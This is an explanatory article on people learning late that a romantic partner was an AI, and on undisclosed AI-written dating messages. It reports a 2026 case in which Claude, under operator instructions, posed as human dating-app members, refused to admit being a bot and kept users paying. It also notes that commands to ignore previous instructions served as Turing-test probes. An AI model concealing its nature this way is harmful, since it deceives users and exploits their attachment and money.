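# Learning Late That a Relationship Partner Was an AI: Harms, Causes and Duties to Disclose

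## What does it mean to learn late that a partner was an AI?

A concealed AI partner is an AI that someone treats as a friend, lover or confidant while believing it to be a person. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made such partners cheap to run, because one model can write fluent messages in thousands of conversations at once. Some people eventually find out, and discovery is the moment when they learn that the partner, or the partner's words, came from an AI.

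The following case is invented and combines features of several real ones. Graham, a widower of 58, joins a dating app that promises real members only. Tessa, 51, writes first and asks about the dog in his photograph. Soon they write every evening. When the dog has an operation on a Thursday, she asks the next day how it went. In the second week he tells her about his wife's last months, which he has never described to his children. By then he is buying message credits every few days. In the fourth week he asks for a video call. Tessa puts him off twice, then a woman who looks like the photographs appears for three minutes before the connection drops. In the ninth week he reads a news story that names the app. Software had written nearly everything Tessa sent him, and the woman on the call was a paid part-timer.

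### What makes it late

Graham's knowledge came late because he had already acted on the belief that Tessa was a person, not because nine weeks had passed. He had grown attached to her, told her private things (psychologists call this self-disclosure), and spent money. Someone who confides an illness to a stranger and learns an hour later that the stranger was an AI has also learned late. This is hardly true of someone who has traded jokes about football for a month and would not much mind losing the contact.

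A person who uses a declared AI companion, a chatbot for friendship or romance, knows that it is an AI before becoming attached to it. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began by asking Claude to count the calories in her dogs' food and later fell in love with a customised version of it named Theodore. Claude also wrote the messages on a network of fake dating apps, which its developer, Anthropic, exposed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Users of those apps were told they were writing to people, whereas Vera knew she was writing to an AI as she grew attached.

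### Four arrangements

What a person learns at discovery depends on which human, if any, took part in the relationship. In the simplest arrangement, no human did, and the model wrote every message as a persona whose name, pictures and life story were made up by an operator (the business or person who builds a service on a developer's model and gives the model its standing instructions). According to *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技, the operator of the fake dating apps forbade Claude to admit to being a bot on accounts that Claude ran alone, and told it to make excuses when users asked for photographs or a video call.

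A persona can also combine automated chat with a real person who steps in at difficult moments. CNA's *'They did actually feel real'* (2026) reports that three in four profiles on the apps were AI and that the studio behind them hired real people mainly for video calls. This is Tessa's arrangement. It is harder to see through because the user has seen a real person on video and has good reason to stop doubting. When Graham finds out, he learns that the woman exists but isn't the one who knew about his wife.

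In chatfishing, by contrast, a real person, who may sincerely want the relationship, uses an AI to write messages to a date or partner without telling them. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) compares this to the French play in which Cyrano de Bergerac writes love letters for a handsomer man. The partner discovers that the person was real but an AI wrote the messages. Paid staff can work this way too. 凤凰网科技 reports that the software on the fake dating apps offered the part-timers three ready replies to each incoming message, and they picked one to send.

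In the remaining arrangement, a companion app states from the first day, on its download page or in small type above the chat, that its characters are AI, but the character tells the user that it is a real person. It is hard to say when the user discovered that the partner was an AI, because they may have read the label and believed it before the character persuaded them otherwise.

One service can mix these arrangements, as the dating apps did. A user who learns that "it was AI" may still be unable to find out which messages or conversations involved a person.

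### How a language model keeps up a persona

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it keeps no record of Graham between messages. Each time he writes, the service assembles a text for the model to continue, and Tessa's apparent character comes from that text.

The model's input begins with standing instructions, which the user normally never sees. They describe the character the model should play, including its age, job and manner of writing, and list things to avoid. The conversation so far comes next, so a reply on Friday can follow from what Graham wrote on Thursday. Long relationships produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many services add stored memory. The software saves notes or old messages, searches them when something relevant comes up, and adds the results to the model's input. This is enough to produce the question about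 the dog's operation.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used stored messages to imitate a particular living person. It searched ten years of one author's private messages for material and combined what it found with written instructions. An invented persona starts without such an archive but gains one as the user talks, so each thing Graham confides makes the next reply more personal.

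### Can people tell?

The best-known evidence comes from the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose first results circulated in 2025, used his original three-party design. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, both trying to seem human, and after at most five minutes had to pick the person. A machine that interrogators cannot tell from the person will be picked about half the time.

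The researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, interrogators judged it, rather than the actual human, to be the human in 73% of its games. LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, the two models won 36% and 38% respectively. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, which indicates that most interrogators were paying attention. Much of the models' success depended on the persona instructions, which an operator supplies.

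Jones and Bergen then ran a version with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often did no better in either version. Jones concluded in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human.

Newer tests with smaller samples had similar results. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has relatively little training text and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 finally picked the correct player as the human, 16 picked the machine as the human and 3 were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial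 Finnish as a sign of a person. The model wrote its own role instructions from a description of the experiment, whereas the models that Jones and Bergen tested needed a persona written by the researchers.

Even knowing a person gives limited protection against an AI imitation of them. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 friends and colleagues of one author chat with two hidden partners for up to ten minutes. The participants picked the author over an AI imitation in 13 of 20 rounds, and picked the imitation over a human friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, but with so few rounds only a very large difference would have shown. Wellyanto and colleagues also cite a separate study in which imitations of a person failed to fool acquaintances but did far better with strangers. A concealed AI partner on a dating app, such as Tessa, has an easier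 task because she began as a stranger and there is no real Tessa to compare her with.

People are better at recognising an AI when they can hear or see it. In a test with spoken dialogues, *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified about 73% correctly. Recognition was easier still on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 paid participants on calls with an animated AI agent without warning them. Afterwards, 80.5% reported that they had realised within ten seconds, and 1% that they never had. These answers probably overstate how many noticed, because the question asked how long it took them and so revealed that the agent was an AI. But the agents were also slow to reply, taking nearly four seconds on average, compared with about a quarter of a second for people in conversation. An operator whose AI is convincing in text but not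 on video therefore has a reason to hire someone for the calls.

### Five minutes and nine weeks

None of these tests resembles Graham's situation closely, and the differences pull in both directions.

The laboratory test was harder for the machine than Graham's situation in several ways. The interrogators knew that one of the two witnesses was an AI, and their only task was to identify it. Graham had no such warning and no second partner for comparison. Jones and Bergen note that in an earlier test with only one partner to assess, people judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. In their own study, the most effective questions were strange ones, such as nonsense words or commands to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models have learned from a great deal of writing about love and loss. People who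 are courting mostly talk about such experiences and seldom test each other with nonsense.

Weeks of contact give a persona many more chances to slip than a brief exchange does. It may contradict itself, forget something, or keep refusing to meet. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a theoretical paper on AI copies of people, distinguishes the number of exchanges from the months they span. More exchanges expose inconsistency. Over many months, it also becomes noticeable if nothing happens in the partner's life, since a real person gets ill, changes jobs and is altered by it. Brunet conjectures that style is enough to convince a stranger briefly, that memory matters more over a middling period, and that only a history of real consequences would satisfy someone close over the long run. Brunet also concedes that the conjecture fails if software can easily fake such a history. This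 concession is serious for a romance conducted entirely in text, because the user has only the partner's word for the illness and the new job.

In the measurements so far, longer conversations have helped judges detect AI only slightly, if at all. LLaMa with the same persona, judged by online workers from the same recruitment site, won 65% of games of up to five minutes and 56% of fifteen-minute games, a drop that could easily be chance. Within the fifteen-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The Finnish games lasted much longer, but judges typically asked only about five questions. The usual test also makes the two sides take strict turns, as *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) points out, while people who message each other send several lines in a row or break off and come back. Jones and Bergen call for tests of an hour or several hours.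 The experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) ran for seven days, but nobody has measured detection over the two or three months that an online courtship can take.

### The people who never find out

If Graham had missed the news story, he would remember Tessa as a woman who lost interest and stopped replying one day, perhaps when he stopped buying credits. He would never have responded to researchers recruiting people deceived by an AI, because he would not have known he was one of them.

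This gap affects every claim about discovery. People who never find out appear in no study of it, and nobody knows how many there are. The fake dating apps give an idea of the scale, since their personas chatted with at least 25,000 different users in two weeks of April 2026, according to an Anthropic count reported by 凤凰网科技. Anthropic could count these users because it saw how the operator was using Claude. It did not say whether any of them had complained to the police, and the count does not measure how many know even now.

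The known cases are unlikely to be typical. They over-represent clumsy operations, schemes that reached the newspapers, and victims who lost enough money to start asking questions. Harm in these cases could therefore be worse than average, or it could be milder if the most skilful deceptions last longest, take the most from their victims and are never discovered. The data cannot show which is true, and a survey of known victims cannot establish what share of all concealed relationships end in distress.

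Asking the general public whether they have ever been fooled does not fill the gap, because people's suspicions are unreliable. In the online discussions studied in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), 61% of people in groups without an AI believed their group had one. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined 1,157 crisis-line conversations in which clients suspected that their counsellor was a machine, often after impersonal, repetitive or slow replies. A survey would miss Graham but count a dater who wrongly took a dull human match for an AI.

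Experimenters can avoid leaving anyone out of the count by assigning people to a concealed AI and telling all of them at the end. But these volunteers learn the truth from a researcher on a fixed date, after days instead of months, and they have usually not spent their savings or told the partner secrets they had kept from their children.

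## How do AI partners end up on dating apps as if they were people?

Dating services invented members long before language models could write for them. A new site has few members, and many established ones have far more men than women. Made-up profiles are a cheap way to fill these gaps. In the 2010s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, brought two cases that show how this worked when the software was crude.

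### Fake profiles before language models

In October 2014, the FTC took its first action against an online dating service, the English company JDI Dating (FTC, 2014). JDI ran 18 websites where anyone could set up a profile for free. New users immediately began to receive messages that appeared to come from nearby members who wanted to flirt or meet. To reply, they had to buy a membership at $10 to $30 a month. Almost all the messages came from computer-generated profiles that the company called "Virtual Cupids". The only sign of this was a small "v" inside a "C" on the profile page, which the FTC thought users were unlikely to see, let alone understand.

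JDI Dating paid $616,165 in redress, which also settled charges over automatic renewals. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to ABA Journal's *'Virtual cupids' duped dating website members, FTC suit says; company settles*. The settlement order requires the company to tell potential members if they will receive messages from virtual profiles. This is an early example of a duty to disclose even when nobody asks.

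Ashley Madison, a Canadian site for people seeking affairs, did the same thing on a much larger scale. The site promised "thousands of women" in the user's city, the law firm ZwillGen notes, but 16 million of the 19 million users in the FTC's case were men. Staff created fake profiles of women, which the company called engager profiles. Summaries of the complaint differ on the number. The law firm Kelley Drye gives 24,414, and MediaPost's *Ashley Madison Settles With FTC Over Hack* gives more than 28,400 for 2014. Staff wrote to men through these profiles, and automated programs also answered men. Only paying users could send messages or chat, so a man had to pay before he could reply to an invented woman.

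The FTC (2016) charged the operators with telling members that these messages came from actual women. The practice had stopped in August 2014, and the case came only after hackers published the records of more than 36 million users in 2015. The settlement covered the poor security as well as the fake women. The court order set a judgment of $8.75 million, of which the operators had to pay the FTC $828,500, plus the same amount to 13 states and the District of Columbia. The two payments came to about nine cents for each of the 19 million Americans the FTC said the operators had lured with fake profiles. According to the FTC's chair in CyberScoop's *Ashley Madison owners agree to pay $1.6M for lax cybersecurity*, the agency suspended about 90% of the penalty because the full sum would have bankrupted the company.

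Both services used invented members mainly to get customers to the payment page, and a flirtatious opening line can do that. Keeping someone's affection for months takes far more writing, and is profitable only if the service charges for the conversation itself.

### Payment by the message

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) examined dating sites that charge in this way and belong to the Social Discovery Group, a company headquartered in Malta. On one of them, AmoLatina, membership started at $9.99 a month, but almost every action also required credits, which cost 40 to 80 cents each. A minute of chat took one credit, so an hour cost $24 to $48. An email took ten credits, or $4 to $8, and opening or sending a video took fifteen. One customer, Maria in Cyprus, spent $61,141 in about two years on conversations with the profiles of three men, none of whom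 ever spoke to her live.

A dating site that sells credits for messages earns more with each reply, whereas a subscription site earns the same however often its members write. The site that sells credits earns nothing more from a couple once they exchange telephone numbers and talk elsewhere. The founder of a website that checks dating profiles told ICIJ that an honest platform lets customers move to direct contact once they have a personal connection.

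Answering chats on some dating sites resembles a job, and the person in the photographs may not be the one doing it. AmoLatina's published rules require non-paying members to spend at least eight hours a week online and to answer 60% of chats within ten minutes. A Colombian model told ICIJ that she received about $83 for her first profile photographs and never wrote to anyone, because the recruiters wrote the messages. The Russian news outlet Verstka, according to ICIJ's account, described a firm in Georgia whose staff worked in shifts around the clock, posing as ordinary users, and could choose from up to 300 profiles at a time. Software companies advertised tools for such workers, including ready-made phrases and an "autopilot" that chats while the worker is offline.

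The Social Discovery Group denies employing models or chat operators and says it prohibits profiles run by bots or third parties. It told ICIJ that it had hired an outside firm to investigate the Georgian business and had suspended payments to its affiliate partner. Malta's consumer authority is assessing whether to open a formal investigation. A US lawsuit alleges that the group's sites are full of fake profiles. The case, against a company that provides services to the sites, is in arbitration.

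ICIJ's account shows what the work involved before language models could do it. Workers kept up many affectionate conversations at once, using invented life stories, at all hours and in the customer's language. Wages limited how many conversations a business could run. The account doesn't establish that a language model wrote to Maria.

### The network of 2026

The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps that ran on Claude removed most of that limit. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, the studio had more than 20 apps and used Claude both to build them and to write the messages. It targeted users in the United States. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted at least 25,000 users. More than 4,700 AI personas wrote to them in that period, and Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages. The often-repeated figure of three in four refers to the profiles that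 a user swiped through, about three AI personas for each real person, and not to the share of conversations or messages that an AI wrote.

The apps looked like any other dating app. New users swiped through photographs and matched with some of them. The software generated fake likes and profile visits so that somebody always seemed interested. Matching and messaging used up an allowance. When it ran out, users bought coins in the app to refill it, as AmoLatina's customers bought credits.

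Once a match began to talk, Claude followed instructions to take the relationship through a fixed series of stages. Anthropic did not publish the stages, but a fixed sequence means that the operator had planned how the intimacy would develop before the user wrote anything. Each step gave the user a reason to spend more of the allowance. The instructions resembled those for ordinary role-play or a companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The software also tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot, but Anthropic does not say how the studio used this information.

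The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation. The studio paid them for each message, each video call and each time they followed a user back on social media, and they could withdraw their earnings once these passed a low threshold. A smaller model from another company wrote the three suggested replies they chose from. The same model scored faces for attractiveness and screened photographs and voice recordings. An image-editing model produced the personas' pictures.

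This arrangement used people for the few tasks the software did badly. AmoLatina's rules required people to send thousands of replies and, officially, to make a video call twice a month. The studio could leave the replies to Claude and pay people mainly to appear on video.

### Why a video call no longer settles it

For years, a live video call was good evidence of who had written an account's messages. A swindler using stolen photographs could not show the same face on camera, so a person who appeared with that face and answered questions had probably written the messages. That conclusion relied on the unstated assumption that the person who can appear on camera for an account also types its messages.

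On the studio's apps, this assumption failed even for the real people. When a user matched with one of the paid workers and messaged her, she could reply by tapping one of the three suggestions written by the smaller model. According to Anthropic, her tap took precedence over any automatic reply Claude was preparing at the same moment, which implies that Claude could also answer when she did not. She was the woman in the photographs and may have been on the call, but she may have written none of the messages that made the user want to see her.

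Asking her about earlier conversations does not show that she wrote the messages, because she could have read them on her screen. Asking her to wave or hold up three fingers rules out a recording, but it does not show who wrote last week's messages. A new photograph proves even less. The Colombian model said that when a man wanted proof, recruiters would ask for a picture on the spot so that he would believe she was there. When no worker was free, the studio's software offered pre-recorded "video" instead, much as AmoLatina sent Maria recorded clips to reassure her.

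Anthropic says the studio used calls and social media follows to convince users that the app was authentic. A user who has spoken to one real member has less reason to doubt the next profile, which is probably an AI persona.

Checks still work if they take as much of the operator's time as the user's. A worker can make three-minute video calls to dozens of people in a day, but she cannot spend every evening talking to each of them or meet them all for coffee. A partner who appears briefly on camera and then always returns to text has therefore passed only a check that takes the operator little time.

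### How much the software wrote

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how intense these relationships were. Claude sent 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users in two weeks, an average of at most about 94 per user, or nearly seven a day. Each of the 4,700 personas sent an average of about 500 messages, or 36 a day. These figures exclude the messages users sent.

Seven messages a day is a plausible pace for a courtship, but that is an average, and users' experiences could have varied widely. If half the users lost interest after 10 messages, the other half received about 179 each. A user could also talk to several personas at once, so 94 messages might be one absorbing conversation or ten shallow ones. Anthropic did not publish the distribution, which would show how many people had time to grow attached. The data also cover only two weeks, so they don't show how long anyone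 had already been on the apps.

The daily total of about 169,000 messages gives a better idea of how much labor the software saved. A person who wrote one message every minute for eight hours would write 480. Matching Claude's output would have taken about 350 such people working seven days a week, each keeping track of dozens of invented lives. The studio could also run roughly one persona for every five users, so a suspicious user who compared notes with a friend might well find that they had been talking to different women.

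These figures leave out the suggestions the smaller model wrote for the workers, because Anthropic could count only what its own model produced.

### AI-made faces as advertising

Anthropic does not say how users found the studio's apps. *Fauxmantic Overtures*, published in March 2026 by Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation, documents one way people reach a different group of dating sites.

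The process starts on social media, where Graphika found dozens of accounts, pages and groups, including 43 on Facebook, that posted pictures and short videos of attractive people supposedly looking for a partner. AI had generated or altered much of this material. Many posts gave the person's location, interests and preferences in a partner. The pages targeted particular groups, such as older people, admirers of wealthy men or people seeking a partner of a certain ethnicity. The largest page had 342,000 followers.

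Links in the posts led to 26 small dating sites, which sent anyone who tried to register to one of 10 larger sites. Graphika linked the larger sites to SuccessfulMatch, a US-registered company. Some of the small sites probably belonged to outsiders who earned a commission for each sign-up, so SuccessfulMatch may not have controlled them. The company's app for daters over 50 had more than 500,000 downloads on Google's store. Users complained there about expensive subscriptions and scammers. Graphika judged that AI had very likely written some of the glowing reviews.

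Graphika calls the network a scam, but its evidence concerns the advertising. It did not find that an AI wrote the messages members received after signing up. A man who joined because of an invented woman on Facebook might then have met real members, human swindlers or nobody. The findings do show that invented people can now reach someone before he joins a dating site, and he may not have been looking for one. JDI Dating's Virtual Cupids could contact people only after they had made a profile.

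In 2025, Graphika reported little use of generative AI in romance scams, but it has since seen operators move from stolen photographs to detailed invented personas. This removes a safeguard for users. Maria identified the men in her videos through a reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, but a newly generated face doesn't belong to a real person whom the search could identify.

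### After the exposure

Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and those its employees held directly, and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google. It also informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. These steps cut the apps off from the accounts Anthropic had identified, but do not prevent the studio from connecting the same personas to another model. Anthropic did not say whether the apps had stopped working.

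No regulator is publicly known to have brought a case against the studio, whose name Anthropic withheld. As far as is publicly known, the FBI has offered only general advice. In KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, from September 2026, the head of the FBI's Salt Lake City office urged victims to report their losses. KSL added that agents work to shut down bogus websites and can sometimes help recover money.

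Apple has since changed its rules for dating apps, but its stated aims are accurate age ratings and compliance with local rules, as Rechsteiner (2026) reports in *App Store*. From 16 November 2026, developers must declare whether an app has dating or relationship features, and apps that do will receive a minimum age rating of 18, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Sets 18+ Minimum for Apps With Dating or Relationship Features* (2026). Developers have until 12 January 2027 to complete the declarations. The new category covers both apps that connect real people and apps that offer a virtual companion, and an app may do both. A studio that filled its app with AI personas could therefore declare the category truthfully without revealing that the members were artificial.

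How much the 25,000 users lost is unknown. 凤凰网科技 pointed out that Anthropic did not publish the amounts or the users' ages or sex. Anthropic also gave no coin prices, so revenue cannot be estimated from the message counts. US losses to romance scams were nearly $1 billion in 2025 according to FBI data cited by KSL, and $1.47 billion according to FTC data cited by ICIJ, but neither total separates AI from human swindlers. Both totals also leave out users who still believe that their matches were real, because those users see no crime to report.

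It is also unknown whether anyone told the users. Anthropic dealt with the studio, not its users, and probably had no way to contact them. Apple and Google keep records of who installed an app and could in principle send a notice, but neither is known to have done so. Anthropic published a list of ten of the brands, including DORA, KIRA and GRACECHAT, but knew the other versions only by internal numbers. Someone who had used one of the ten could recognise its name in a news story, but people who had used the other versions would not find them named on the list.

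## What if the partner is real but an AI wrote the messages?

Suppose Tessa had been a real woman who liked Graham and hoped to meet him, but hated writing messages and let a chatbot help. Graham would have been right that she existed, but he would still have been mistaken in a way that depends on how much of the writing she handed over.

### From a corrected sentence to a whole courtship

In the mildest case, Tessa writes the message, the chatbot fixes her spelling, and Graham thinks she spells a little better than she does. If she asks for an opening line instead, the chatbot may pick out the dog in his photograph and suggest a question about it. When she sends the question, Graham believes that she noticed the dog and wondered about it.

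The most common use of AI in dating, according to ABC News, is drafting messages and interpreting replies. People paste a match's words into ChatGPT or upload screenshots of the chat, and Scientific American describes "wingman" apps, such as Rizz and Winggg, that help users chat up their matches. If Tessa sends whatever a chatbot proposes, Graham's mistake is more serious. He has told her about his wife's last months and thinks she took this in and thought about how to answer, but she may have skimmed it and copied the chatbot's reply.

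In the most extreme cases, the software carries on the courtship alone. According to Contexts, the journalist Eli Tan gave AI clones information about his hobbies and mannerisms and had them chat with matches and go on virtual "first dates". Anyone who mistook a clone for Tan would have been wrong to think he was even reading their messages. They would have been in much the same position as Graham with the invented Tessa, except that they might later have met the real Tan.

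These differences depend on more than how many words the AI wrote. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) regards a chatbot as a mere instrument when it corrects spelling or suggests synonyms, but as a third party once it interprets the partner and proposes what to say and why. By that standard, a chatbot could shape the relationship without writing any of the messages, for instance by telling Tessa that Graham is still grieving and advising her to wait before suggesting a meeting.

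Rehearsing with a chatbot is different, because the other person receives nothing it wrote. In *Stuck in the Turing Matrix*, Collins (2026) sorted 2,716 posts and comments about AI from Reddit's dating forum by topic and judged how authentic and how deceptive each practice was. Collins classed men's use of AI to write to women as both inauthentic and deceptive, and practising on a chatbot as inauthentic but not deceptive.

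### The covert triad

Wang and Luppi call the hidden arrangement a "covert triad". The term draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who argued that adding a third member changes the nature of a pair's relationship because it makes mediation, alliances and secrets between two of the three possible. A couple's therapist is also a third party, but both partners know about the therapist. When the sender doesn't disclose AI help, the recipient believes that only two parties are involved.

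Wang and Luppi studied how people describe this by collecting 131 public items from 2023 to 2026: 55 Reddit posts, 41 videos, and 35 essays and articles. They labelled recurring ideas, grouped the labels into themes, and recorded the kind of evidence each item offered. In 62 items, people described their own use of AI, and in 26, the partner who received the messages gave the account. The rest were commentary, satire and advertising.

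They found that discovery makes recipients look back on the whole exchange as inauthentic. One wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT to write every card he had given her and every apology over several months. She had presumably accepted those apologies, so the discovery reopened quarrels that had seemed settled. Another recipient felt tricked after confiding in a partner whose responses turned out to be AI-generated.

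Negative responses to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones in the collection, although Wang and Luppi give no count. In one exception, a wife was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but decided that it showed he cared and used it to start some difficult conversations. Another couple, stuck in an argument about chores, had ChatGPT's voice mode "translate" each of them to the other, so neither was hiding the AI use. Partners' reactions seemed to depend less on the AI use itself than on whether they saw it as effort or as a way to avoid effort.

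The lopsided reactions are weak evidence of how recipients in general react. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and they acknowledge that such searches favour covert and contested use. Some of the posts came from a forum called AmIOverreacting, where people go when they are already upset. Women who didn't mind, or who never found out, had little or no reason to post. The finding about rereading is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the ratio of reactions. Several people independently described the same experience, which is good evidence that it happens but doesn't show how often.

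### How common it is and how daters judge it

The most quoted figure on AI use in dating comes from *Singles in America*, an annual survey that the dating company Match funds and conducts with the Kinsey Institute, which researches sexuality and relationships. In 2025, 26% of the 5,001 US singles surveyed used AI in their dating lives, including nearly half of those aged 18 to 27, according to Match (2025). An earlier edition found 6%, ScienceBlog reports. These figures don't measure chatfishing. The 26% includes people who used AI to filter matches or reflect on their dating habits, according to the survey's website, so the share who had it write messages must be smaller.

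In early 2025, the trade association Bitkom polled 1,006 people in Germany aged 16 and over. Of those who used dating platforms, 19% said they had used AI-generated text to help with phrasing in a chat, according to The Star's *Is using AI in online dating helping or harming the search for love?* (2025). That result doesn't show how much AI-generated text they used.

Daters' opinions of AI help depend on the task. Match Group's *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits* reports the company's own spring 2026 survey of about 1,000 US singles aged 18 to 39. Nearly half (47%) viewed AI in romantic contexts negatively, yet 64% could see it helping their own dating. About a quarter thought it might help them start a conversation (26%) or keep one going (27%). Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, sells such help, so it has an interest in the favorable answers. The daters ABC News interviewed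 also disagreed about which uses were acceptable. A 25-year-old man could accept AI icebreakers but would consider any later use a "small red flag". A 27-year-old woman would rather receive an AI-written goodbye than silence, and a 22-year-old woman would not answer AI-written messages.

Unlike these surveys, one that the dating platform Fledge.Love ran in late 2025 asked the same people about both sides of the exchange. Two of the platform's employees helped design the survey of 2,617 users, and researchers at the University of Notre Dame later analysed the answers independently. Users saw mock-ups of an AI agent that would message their matches, then said how they would feel if it talked to a potential partner while they were away and if someone else's agent responded to them. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that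 40.7% were more willing to use their own agent than to engage with another person's, 2.1% had the opposite preference, and 36.1% rejected both.

About a quarter of the users were in a group where nearly everyone wanted to try an agent or thought they might, but only 10% would fully engage with an agent that contacted them. People in this group would be sending others something they do not want to receive themselves.

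The result is limited as evidence about chatfishing. Users answered an in-app prompt, nearly two-thirds were men, and about nine in ten completed the Russian form. The two questions differed in wording as well as in role, and Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) that this may explain part of the gap. More importantly, the survey described an autonomous agent that the recipient knows about. The possible answers, which the paper prints in full, include "I only want to chat with a real person". The survey did not ask how users would feel if they learned afterwards that they had been chatting with an agent, or that a real match had used AI only to polish a few lines.

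### The feeling and the phrasing

People who use AI this way argue, with some justification, that the feeling is theirs and the AI supplies only the words. Wang and Luppi quote a Reddit user who felt sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. Another user compared the practice to choosing a greeting card. Wang and Luppi distinguish the work of having a feeling from the work of putting it into words, which they call articulation labour, and argue that a person can hand over only the second.

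Lennart Ante, a professor at Constructor University in Germany, heard the same defence in interviews with 23 people who had used AI for dating profiles or messages. Most felt using AI made them more authentic, according to Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), a summary by an institute that Ante co-founded. Others called early dating a numbers game and said AI was an efficient way to reach the first date.

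Ante also interviewed 22 people who knew or suspected that a match had used AI on them. They described feeling "violated" and "duped". One man had fallen for the way a woman expressed herself, then learned that her words were scripted. His complaint does not contradict the defence, because he never said that she lacked feelings for him. He had used the messages to judge her wit and her attention to him.

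*Originality in online dating profile texts* (van der Zanden, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) found that readers credited the writers of original profiles with more intelligence and a better sense of humour, which made the writers more attractive and increased readers' intention to date them. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages despite the wide use of AI, so a sender cannot assume that every reader allows for AI help. When a message is labelled as written with AI help, readers treat it as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character, according to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025).

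The defence works best between people who already know each other. A husband who regrets a quarrel has a definite feeling to express, and his wife has years of other evidence about him, though she may still think that finding the words himself is part of apologising. The defence is weakest during early courtship. Two strangers on an app have hardly any feelings for each other yet, and messages are most of what each has to go on. Almost all they can learn from those messages is how the other person thinks and whether they are paying attention.

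A sender may also rely on a chatbot to help work out what they feel, as well as how to say it. One user in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell whether they were angry or hurt until ChatGPT asked a question.

### Shyness, second languages and disability

The defence is most appealing for people who come across worse in text than in person. One of Ante's interviewees described herself as "great in person but terrible at texting" and said that her brain short-circuited in front of an empty text box. If she is right about herself, her own messages would mislead a match more than the AI's would, and the first date would confirm the impression the AI gave. For someone who is also shy in person, the AI only postpones the difficulty. Several users in the study dreaded meeting their matches, and one compared preparing for a date to cramming for an exam about a fake version of himself.

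Second-language writers have a stronger case for using AI. One used it so that matches would judge the writer's personality rather than the phrasing. If the AI only translates a joke, the sender still thought of it, so a recipient who credits the sender is right. The case is weaker if the writer types "say something funny about her hiking photo", because the AI then comes up with the joke.

Ante's users cited anxiety, language and efficiency as their reasons, so the argument about disabled daters has to be made without testimony from them. A man whose hands tire after a few words might type "sorry about your dog, mine had that op, ask how he's eating" and let software write it out. He remembered the dog and cared enough to ask, so a recipient who reads the message as a sign of his attention is right. He would mislead her if he had forgotten the dog and the software had reminded him, unless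 his disability affects memory. In that case the reminder is also an aid, and it is much harder to say whether he has misled her.

All three cases depend on whether the AI supplies the quality that the recipient is trying to judge. That is a better test than the amount of AI text, but only the sender can apply it. Telling the recipient would help, but explaining an anxiety disorder or a disability before the first date is harder than telling a stranger "my English is poor". Constructor University's *Love at first prompt?* (2026) reports Ante's view that a ban could penalise people who rely on AI for legitimate reasons. Ante prefers optional disclosure that a platform can verify. Even that may not satisfy recipients. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment in which a brief disclosure only partly restored a message's apparent effort and authenticity.

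### Cyrano and the greeting card

The comparison with Cyrano de Bergerac is only partly apt. In Edmond Rostand's 1897 play, Cyrano's letters to Roxane express his own love for her, and when she learns the truth at the end, she discovers that he is the man she has loved all along. Someone who falls for a chatbot's phrasing has no such author to discover, only a sender who may be sincere but did not write the words that won them over.

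The printed verse in a greeting card is openly borrowed, but friends have always helped with difficult letters in secret. A friend gets tired, though, and may refuse to help or might reveal the secret. Wang and Luppi see AI help as new in its scale, its speed and how easy it is to hide. Because AI is always available, people can use it for every good-night message as well as for the one letter that mattered.

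AI-written messages can also sound alike. One recipient complained that the long, emotional messages had all started to sound identical. The recipient's own words also go to a company's servers when the sender pastes them into a chatbot. Graham told one woman about his wife's death and would not have expected her to share it with one. Wang and Luppi mention someone in another study who balked at sharing a partner's messages with an AI because "it's also their texts".

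### What dating companies forbid and sell

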